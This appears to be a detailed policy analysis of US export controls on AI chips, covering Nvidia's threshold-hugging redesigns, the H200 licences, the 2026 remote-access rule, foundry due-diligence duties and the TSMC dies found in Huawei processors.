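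More demand also seems unlikely to help Huawei much at the moment. Its customers already want more chips than it can make, and extra orders mainly push up prices while memory is short. A protected market would help more if Huawei could use the money to increase production. It therefore matters whether governments restrict chips alone or chipmaking tools and memory as well. Restricting only Nvidia's chips gives a Chinese competitor customers and leaves it free to buy the equipment it needs to serve them.

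Forkast also cites a forecast by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that domestic producers' share of China's AI chip supply will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and that domestic capacity will exceed demand by 2028. The forecast for 2028 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates for memory. It could be right if Bernstein is counting capacity to make dies, or if it expects Chinese demand to remain low, but in either case China would still have far less computing power than the United States.

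Controls on chipmaking tools may also encourage Chinese substitutes for those tools. A Chinese foundry that can buy from ASML has little commercial reason to help a domestic toolmaker improve a worse machine. If the foundry can't buy from ASML, the domestic toolmaker gains a customer and a place to test its equipment. Dassen argues that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development for this reason. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the mechanism is plausible. CSIS makes a similar case and wants the United States to export more critical technology so that China continues to depend on it.

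Representative John Moolenaar, who supports the bill, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out anyway. Some Chinese policy supports his prediction. In December 2025, China began requiring its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, even though ASML was still allowed to sell many DUV machines there. Continued sales were therefore not enough to persuade China to stay dependent. But earlier controls may have contributed to the requirement, and nobody can observe what China would have done without them.

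High memory prices are also creating a substitute supplier, and would do so under any export policy. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same period of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT has three large factories and could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month with three more. AI data centres caused much of the memory shortage behind these prices, so spending on them is helping to fund a company that may later end China's HBM bottleneck.

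The fourth premise therefore looks weaker than the other three. Controls probably encourage a Chinese substitute, but they can also slow it down more than they encourage it, as seems to have happened so far with EUV machines and HBM.

### Is the opportunity to regulate through hardware closing?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governments have a limited time in which to build rules into AI chips. A rule on a few firms can now reach most of the world's accelerators because chip manufacturing is concentrated, but Ansari expects that concentration to decline. The most ambitious built-in functions, such as circuits that measure how much computing a chip has done, don't yet exist in usable form. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain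 them. Work begun in December 2026 would then have its full effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Most forecasts about China end before those dates. Epoch AI expects the shortage of Chinese HBM to ease as production grows towards 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through that year. The forecasts give no firm basis for assuming that the present concentration will last until 2034. The four-year estimate for deployment may be too long, though, because a new design spreads faster when chip sales are growing as quickly as they are now.

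Current evidence that concentration is declining is weaker than Ansari's argument suggests. TSMC still has about 90% of leading-edge capacity, ASML has no competitor in EUV, and three firms make nearly all HBM. Nvidia's share of computing power sold hardly changed between early 2024 and the end of 2025. New factories in the United States, Japan and Europe will spread production across more countries, but TSMC and other firms subject to American rules will run most of them.

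The opportunity Ansari warns about is already closing for chips that Chinese firms design and make. A Chinese designer using a Chinese foundry has no reason to obey an American hardware rule, and each year more of China's new chips will come from such firms. Only an agreement with China would bring these chips under a common rule. Most other countries still have no large alternative to chips that TSMC makes.

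That would change if Huawei had enough chips to export in large numbers. The Straits Times reported that Huawei is already looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, but it can't yet meet demand at home. Once it can, a foreign buyer who objects to a location check or a usage limit in Nvidia's chips could choose Huawei's instead, and American regulators would have to consider how many buyers each new requirement might drive away.

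## Export thresholds that act as design rules

American export law sets thresholds for AI chips above which an exporter needs a licence, and BIS has mostly presumed that it would refuse licences for China. China accounted for $17.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, or 13%, so the company had a strong reason to stay under the thresholds. Although the law doesn't prescribe how to build a chip, the thresholds have had much the same effect as a design specification for the chips Nvidia sells in China.

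### How the rules measure a chip

Entry 3A090 on the US control list sets the limits. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which a National Law Review article (2026) describes as twice the peak multiply-accumulate rate, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. The rate is doubled because data sheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so anyone can calculate TPP by multiplying the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

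Nvidia's data sheet lists the most powerful version of the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it lists 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. If the results for two bit lengths differ, the higher one counts. The data sheet also lists speeds twice as high for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, but 3A090 doesn't count those speeds.

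Nvidia's H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15% of the H100's.

Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, is harder to rate. Its training speed of 35 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers gives a rating of 35,000 × 4 = 140,000. The higher speed that Nvidia advertises for running trained models, 50 quadrillion, gives 200,000. Under the control entry, exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer claims, but the 50 quadrillion depends partly on a compression technique, which BIS might treat like the excluded shortcut for zeros. Both ratings are far above every limit, so the difference matters for the newer rule on data centres but not for whether Rubin needs a licence for China.

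The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Dies made with older, flat transistors don't count. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. The H20 uses the same die with most of the arithmetic disabled, which lowers its density to 2.9.

Under the limits that BIS set in 2023, a data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it fits any row of this table:

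| TPP | Performance density | Part of 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | b |

Chips under part b fall in what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls a "gray zone", where exporters had to notify BIS and could then ship if the agency didn't object.

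The density threshold stops designers from avoiding the licence requirement by making smaller chips. A chip built with the H100's technology on a die of 200 square millimetres would have a TPP of about 3,900, well below 4,800, but a buyer could connect four of them to get the equivalent of an H100. The small chip would still need a licence because its density would be 19.4.

The density limits also set a minimum die size. A chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 stays below a density of 3.2 only if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres. A designer who wants to sell that much computing power in China without a licence therefore has to use a very large die.

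### Limits and redesigns from 2022 to 2025

BIS first restricted AI chips by specification in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials assumed that AI capability depended on the speed of each chip and on how many a data centre could connect, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Nvidia's A100 was just above the first threshold, with a TPP of 4,992, and exactly at the second, with main links that ran at 600 gigabytes a second.

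Because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, Nvidia could avoid the requirement by staying below either one. For the A800, which was public by November 2022, it slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and left computing performance unchanged. A similar version of the H100, the H800, followed in 2023 with the H100's full TPP, more than three times the limit. CSIS (2025) reported that BIS later judged the redesigned chips to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

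In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection-speed test and introduced the table of TPP and density. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country. Some companies had asked for longer notice of new rules, but BIS replied that six months' notice of the 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire equipment and stockpile parts.

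Nvidia responded with the H20, which went on sale in early 2024. The new limits did not cover memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. The H20 has 96 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 trillion for the H100. An H20 could therefore be up to a fifth faster than an H100 at generating a chatbot's answers, though it was much slower at training.

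Nvidia also redesigned gaming cards. 3A090 covers chips not designed or marketed for data centres only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,285, and in December 2023 Nvidia introduced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,708. It did the same with the next generation in 2025.

In April 2025, the US government required export licences for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion because it had large stocks of the H20, which it had made for China. That summer the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

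### The H200 licences

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now decides case by case instead of presuming refusal. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. As in 2022, officials evidently chose the numbers to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example along with the H200, has a TPP of 20,919 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

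The rule also makes it almost pointless to design a chip specially for China. For each product, the total computing power exported to China and Macau can't exceed half the total that American customers have received. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. If Nvidia designed a new chip for China and sold none at home, it couldn't export any. Applicants also have to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch.

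An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, and must do so on American territory. The lab checks that the chip's speed, memory and connections don't exceed the figures in the application. It can't have a financial interest in any party to the sale. For an AI chip, this is unusually close to a conventional product standard, with a written specification and an outside tester.

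The chips also can't go to military users. Exporters have to certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American customers. They have to describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on its own customers, and list any remote users from China, Russia and five other countries.

The rule doesn't include the 25% payment, but the government can collect it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States. ABC News reported that Trump called the payment a tariff, which matters legally because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on imports of some advanced chips, including the H200. The new licensing policy applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they go to China.

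The licences have not restored Nvidia's business in China. Eastland reported that the company has stopped selling the H200 there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still sells less advanced chips there. Loosening the export limit had little effect because the Chinese government also influences what Chinese companies buy.

### How closely designers follow a limit

The table compares five of the chips Nvidia redesigned for China with the limit each had to stay below. The connection speeds include the link to the server's main processor, which counted towards the 2022 limit. The TPP figures are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

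| Chip | What BIS limited | Limit | Chip's value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Connection speed, gigabytes a second | 600 | 464 | 23% |
| H800 | Connection speed, gigabytes a second | 600 | 528 | 12% |
| H20 | TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP | 4,800 | 4,708 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090 D | TPP | 4,800 | 4,750 | 1.0% |

The last three are so close to their limits that coincidence is unlikely. Nvidia gave Chinese buyers nearly all the computing power it could legally offer without a licence, and improved features that BIS hadn't limited. A regulator who can state a requirement as a number, and who controls access to a large enough market, can expect designers to meet the requirement and to look for anything the number doesn't cover.

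Nvidia's response to export thresholds is weaker evidence about requirements that add something to a chip. Nvidia made the H20 by disabling parts of an existing die, and made the A800 by slowing existing links. It could make both changes within months, whereas a new design takes 18 to 24. Adding a circuit that doesn't exist yet would be much harder. Nvidia also had an incentive to comply because sales were at stake. A rule for American data centres would have to create an incentive in some other way, such as through fines.

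BIS has considered using export limits to encourage new functions in chips. In its 2023 rule, it asked for proposals for chips that could train small and medium-sized AI models but not the largest ones, and suggested that such chips might not need a licence. One idea was to let up to 256 accelerators communicate freely with each other, but limit their traffic with anything outside the group to 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction, compared with 900 gigabytes a second for the main links of an H100. Each chip would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using keys stored in tamper-proof hardware. BIS asked what this would cost, how long it would take and whether anyone would buy the chips. Its January 2026 rule includes no such exemption.

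### Renting computing power abroad

Limits on exporting chips don't by themselves stop a Chinese company from renting them in another country. According to the National Law Review article, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the controls began, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

The Biden administration tried to control this in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule extended licensing to the whole world and added controls on the weights of some advanced AI models (the numbers a model has learned). It divided countries into three tiers, and BIS would have refused licences by default only for the third, which included China. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), the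 rule was also meant to limit Chinese companies' use of offshore data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, that it would not enforce it.

The replacement, an interim final rule on remote access, came eighteen months later. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

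Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when a data centre's direct customer is training or providing models for a covered company. BIS decides on applications case by case.

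The threshold is quite low. At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s are enough to exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Newer chips reach the threshold sooner:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rubin | 140,000 or 200,000 | 86 or 61 |

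The first three rows are estimates by the National Law Review lawyers, and they are less exact than they look. The lawyers conclude that a data centre would need four racks of 72 B300s to exceed the threshold. But Nvidia rates the version of the B300 in those racks at 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 60,000, so three racks are enough. A single rack of 72 Rubins has a TPP of either 10.1 million or 14.4 million, depending on whether the compression counts. BIS will probably have to settle that question soon, because Nvidia sells the chip by the rack.

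A company that stays below the threshold can still train a large model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s and reported that the final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours. On 757 H800s, which together stay just under 12 million TPP, the same run would take about five months, not counting the experiments that came before it. The threshold limits how fast a company can work but not for how long, so a patient developer could train a model of that size without anyone needing a licence. Larger models would take correspondingly longer.

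The rule counts linked data centres together, including those linked digitally to share resources and balance workloads as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent below the threshold from each of several unconnected operators, though it would struggle to train one large model that way. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

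The companies that sell and run the equipment do most of the compliance work. A supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. The rule also covers chips already abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer, even if the operator had no part in the original import. An operator that already provides this much computing power to covered companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

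An exemption applies to commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users. The data centre must provide covered companies with computing power for that purpose only, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Chinese online retailers and social media companies could benefit. Compliance will be difficult to check, because the chips that rank videos can also train a chatbot, and a supplier may not see which program they are running.

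The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. When deciding on licences, BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report the recipients, products, quantities and TPP every month, according to a second article in National Law Review (2026). This favours American cloud companies over local ones in all five countries. The data-centre threshold also applies to American operators abroad, so it gives them no such advantage.

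The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception for chip manufacturing. It also tightened the conditions for foundries.

### Was remote access already illegal?

BIS maintains that part of this was illegal before November 2026. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now reads this to include chips sent to a data centre in a third country if a Chinese company uses more than half of the centre's computing power, and it has urged companies to report their own violations.

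The wording gives BIS some support. If a Malaysian operator buys 10,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent them all, it is reasonable to say the exporter supplied them for that company. BIS had also reminded exporters in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That guidance didn't settle whether the requirement covered renting chips.

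Most of the record, however, suggests that the larger cloud arrangements were not illegal in themselves. BIS had advised for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. In the 2023 rule itself, BIS asked what additional regulations might be needed for customers who develop large AI models through cloud services. In May 2025 it called such training for Chinese companies a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That guidance would make little sense if the larger arrangements had already been illegal whatever their purpose.

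Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the new rule as closing a gap that had allowed remote access. The firms' scepticism isn't surprising, since they advise companies that may have something to lose, but the earlier guidance supports it. BIS probably has a reasonable case against an exporter who knew that a data centre was being built for one Chinese tenant, but its case looks weak against suppliers that followed its published advice when selling to ordinary cloud companies.

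WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority to apply the new rule to a service that a foreign company provides from a foreign data centre. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Remote Access Security Act

That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS control foreign users' access to restricted chips through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it on 12 January 2026. Two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version, but the Senate had not passed it when WilmerHale wrote in mid-November, and the bill was not law on 4 December.

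The AI Overwatch Act may do this first. It would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Senator David McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, supports its provisions against remote access. Eastland reported that the AI Overwatch Act, like the MATCH Act, is due to be part of the annual defence bill. It was not law on 4 December either.

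The ban on sales would change little at first. A B200 has a TPP of at least 36,000, far above the 21,000 limit, so BIS already presumes that it will refuse a licence to export one. Trump has also said repeatedly that China shouldn't have Blackwell chips. But BIS can change its policy with a new rule, as it did for the H200, while a statute would bind the administration for the full 18 months. Nvidia would then know which limit to design for until at least the middle of 2028.

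Such bills can fail at a late stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips before companies could sell them to China.

### Did the limits slow Chinese AI?

The limits have never closed every legal route at once. Until late 2023, Chinese companies could buy H800s, which were nearly as good as H100s for training. They could then buy H20s until April 2025 and, as most lawyers understood the rules, rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Some also bought smuggled chips. This period is therefore weak evidence of what tight limits would do.

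Even so, the limits made it more expensive to train models on legally exported chips. Reuters reported in early 2024 that an H20 cost Chinese buyers $12,000 to $15,000. An H20 has 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so matching one H100 took $80,000 to $100,000 worth of H20s, when an H100 sold for about $30,000. The H20 was a much better deal for running trained models.

Chinese developers have complained about the restrictions and worked around them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. When training V3, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units just to manage communication between chips. They did this partly because of the slower links, a limit that BIS had set in 2022 and Nvidia had built into the chip.

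China had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips, which further supports the case for the controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that restricting computing power has been critical to keeping the American advantage. Export controls can't explain all of the gap, since American cloud companies also spend far more on data centres. But Chinese buyers are willing to pay high prices for Huawei's chips, which suggests that they want many more chips than they can get.

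The best counterargument is the performance of Chinese AI models. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that China's AI industry remained competitive despite the effort successive administrations had put into the restrictions. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If the purpose was to keep China well behind, a seven-month gap is a modest result. Scarcity may even have helped Chinese developers by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently.

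The argument about efficiency is weaker than it seems, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can use them on far more chips. A short lag doesn't prove that the limits had no effect, since Chinese laboratories might have caught up or taken the lead with unrestricted supplies. But nobody can show that they would have, so supporters of the controls can only assume that the controls caused the lag. The limits have probably done more to reduce how much AI Chinese companies can run, and how many experiments they can do, than to delay the best Chinese models.

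BIS justified its 2023 rule by citing military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. Public comparisons of chatbots reveal very little about any of these. A Chinese military programme that needed a few hundred good chips could probably have obtained them under every version of the rules.

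## Duties placed on foundries and packaging firms

A foundry can obey an export limit on chip performance only if it knows how powerful its customer's chip will be. Until 2025, foundries mostly had to rely on what the designer told them. A rule BIS issued in January of that year requires foundries and outside packaging firms (OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) to treat nearly every advanced chip as a restricted AI chip until a source that BIS trusts has confirmed that it isn't one. No other regime makes manufacturers check AI chip designers in this way.

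### What a foundry can't see

A chip's total processing performance (TPP), the main measure in the export limits, depends on how many arithmetic units the design contains and how fast they run. The foundry has the design file, but working out performance from it is hard, and contracts may forbid the foundry to try, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Customers may also lie, and BIS described persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

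A dishonest customer can also use packaging to get around the rules. It can order modest dies from a foundry and have an outside firm combine several of them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a product well above the limits, so the foundry never sees the finished chip.

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export limits. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, so at the same ratio a chip would reach the 4,800 limit with about 24 billion transistors.

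### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The dies had reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Dutch summary by Tweakers of Reuters' reporting. TSMC immediately stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. The US government later put Sophgo on its trade blacklist.

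Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made almost three million dies matching Sophgo's design. CSIS put the number at more than two million. Each Ascend 910B needs one such die, so even the lower figure was enough to make more processors than China could equip with its stockpile of Samsung memory.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation, and Tweakers reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. US law caps such fines at twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of that size would require at least $500 million of unlawful sales. No penalty appears to have been announced by 4 December 2026. An analyst told Reuters that the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high for TSMC to take the order. TSMC's liability may therefore depend on what it should have suspected, which is hard for a foundry to judge in advance.

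### The presumption

BIS tried to replace that judgement with fixed tests. The January 2025 rule covers logic chips that are made on a 16/14 nm or newer process, or that have non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. This includes practically all AI accelerators, but also phone processors and many car chips. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to export one must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the export entry for AI chips, and that the designer intends it for data centres. Unless the firm overcomes this presumption, it must follow all the licensing rules for 3A090.a chips.

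The original rule allowed any of these people to vouch for a chip:

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must confirm | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | TPP and performance density are below the limits | The designer is on BIS's list or meets its criteria |
| The foundry | The finished package is below the transistor limit | The foundry does the packaging itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China |
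| An approved packaging firm | The finished package is below the transistor limit | The firm is on BIS's list |

The transistor limit is 30 billion. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion for exports from 2029. The regulation doesn't give a higher limit for 2028, presumably by mistake.

A company can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the most transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a die of 280 square millimetres counts as 28 billion, even if the designer used the space less densely. In close cases, the company can count the transistors in the design file with standard software. The total for a package is the sum of the counts for all its advanced logic dies.

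BIS based these duties on the manufacturing process and the transistor count because manufacturers can check both. A foundry knows which process it is running, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging firm. Neither company has to predict how fast the customer's chip will run.

Transistor count is a crude substitute for performance. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, has 92 billion transistors, about three times the test's limit of 30 billion, so it would fail. Apple can avoid the problem because it is an approved designer and its own figures are enough. The test can also miss an AI chip. At the H100's ratio, a chip with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900. That chip would still need a licence wherever the export limits apply, but a foundry that relied on the transistor count might never find out that it did.

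### Approved and authorised companies

BIS initially approved 33 designers and 24 packaging firms. The designers include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Boeing and Nokia. The packaging firms include TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Amkor and ASE. OpenAI, which has its own chip, was not on the original list, but its partner Broadcom was.

Other companies can apply to join either list. The applicant and its ultimate parent must have their headquarters outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and the applicant must have designed, packaged or tested chips or have credible plans to do so. It must disclose its owners, its links to governments and armed forces, and the advanced chips it expects to work on. It must also keep records and let US officials inspect its premises. A committee of US agencies considers its compliance history, its ability to prevent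 misuse and diversion, and the export controls of its home country. BIS can suspend or revoke an approval. A refusal creates no new licence requirement, and the company can apply again.

Until 13 April 2026, a chip designer qualified as authorised if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country from one of two groups made up mostly of US allies, had no ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and agreed to let the foundry report on it. Since then, the 2025 text has also required a designer to apply for approval, and its authorised status ends 180 days after it applies. A company that applied on 14 April 2026 and was still waiting for a decision would have lost that status on 11 October. BIS may have changed these dates since the 2025 text.

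Foundries must send BIS a quarterly report on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips they make for authorised designers, with model names and quantities. Each report includes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. The foundry must say, for example, whether the company lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility, is overpaying, or has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. If it can't explain a "yes", it must investigate further before going ahead with the order. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because few of them can make these chips.

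The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the changes to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or less than 14 minutes each. That estimate seems low for paperwork that can include a background check on a foreign company.

### An order from an unknown designer

Suppose a little-known designer in Singapore, on neither list, orders a 28-billion-transistor die and says it is for networking equipment. The designer actually plans to have an outside packager combine two of these dies with HBM. The finished chip would have 56 billion transistors and, at the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a TPP of about 11,000, more than twice the limit.

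Before 2025, the die alone would not have triggered BIS's 50-billion-transistor warning. Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry has to presume that the die is a restricted chip, and it can't accept the designer's data sheet as proof otherwise. If the packager isn't on BIS's approved list, the foundry can't rely on the packager's statement either. An approved packager would have to count the transistors on both dies, and the total of 56 billion is well over the limit. Either way, the foundry would need a licence under the rule as BIS wrote it.

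The designer could instead tell an approved packager that each package will contain one die and no HBM. The packager could then truthfully confirm that each package has 28 billion transistors, and the order could go ahead. But the designer would receive single-die packages, which are much less useful than bare dies for building a large accelerator.

Sophgo's order would probably have failed the same test. As a Chinese company it couldn't have become an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have needed a trustworthy transistor count for the finished package. To get the dies without a licence, Huawei would have had to deceive an approved packager as well as TSMC.

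### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US industry by revenue, accepted the need for export controls but asked for several changes. Many of its members have to comply with the rule, so the association had an interest in making it less burdensome, but some of its objections are convincing.

The association's best point concerns timing. When the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packager's statement about the finished chip before it ships the wafer, when the packager has only a plan. The association wanted foundries to be able to ship to approved packagers without this statement. That seems safe enough, because the presumption also applies when the packager exports the finished chip, and by then the packager can count what it has packaged.

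The association also asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be used for AI training. But a 10-billion-transistor chip with the same performance and die area per transistor as the H100 would have a TPP of nearly 2,000 and a performance density of over 19, enough to fall under 3A090.a. The association offered to exclude chips with HBM, or with a comparable capability such as direct links between dies, from the exemption, which would remove much of the risk but not all of it.

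The association also suggested an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. It would cover up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. Six hundred dies just under the 30-billion-transistor limit would contain about as many transistors as 225 H100s. One run would matter little, but BIS would need to stop customers from ordering run after run. An exemption for chips that a foundry makes to test its own processes looks safer, because those chips come back to the foundry.

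Designers add "dummy" transistors, which do no calculations, to make manufacturing more even. The association wanted BIS to leave them out of the count. BIS had told companies to count "active and passive" transistors, which could include dummies. The association also noted that a firm that only tests chips can join the packaging list, even though it may be unable to confirm a transistor count.

It was also unclear whether a parent company's approval covers its subsidiaries. The packaging list includes ASE, for example, but not its subsidiary SPIL, one of Nvidia's packaging partners. The list of approved designers includes Amazon but not its chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs.

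BIS seems to have made few concessions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a detailed account of the agency's next major revision, lists none of these exemptions.

### What BIS changed in November 2026

The foundry rule had a weak legal footing for much of its first two years. It relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear after that decision which parts of the framework still applied. A foundry could have argued that it needed a licence only for shipments to countries covered by older controls. *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a member of the House of Representatives pressed the government to enforce a Biden-era control on chipmakers' customer checks, which was almost certainly the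 foundry rule.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 gave the foundry duties their own legal basis. A foundry or packager now needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers in Israel can't become authorised, so those that design such chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

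BIS also stopped foundries and packagers from using the transistor-count routes if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of the country groups that the US treats as security or proliferation risks, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The designer in the earlier example would therefore need approval even for a genuine single-die chip. The National Law Review article advises foundries to screen customers again by location and parent company.

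TSMC immediately put several shipments to Chinese and other designers on hold while it checked their compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, which cites Nikkei Asia. A source told Nikkei that the new BIS rule affected phone and car chips and would hit start-ups in many Asian countries. TSMC has not confirmed the pause, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

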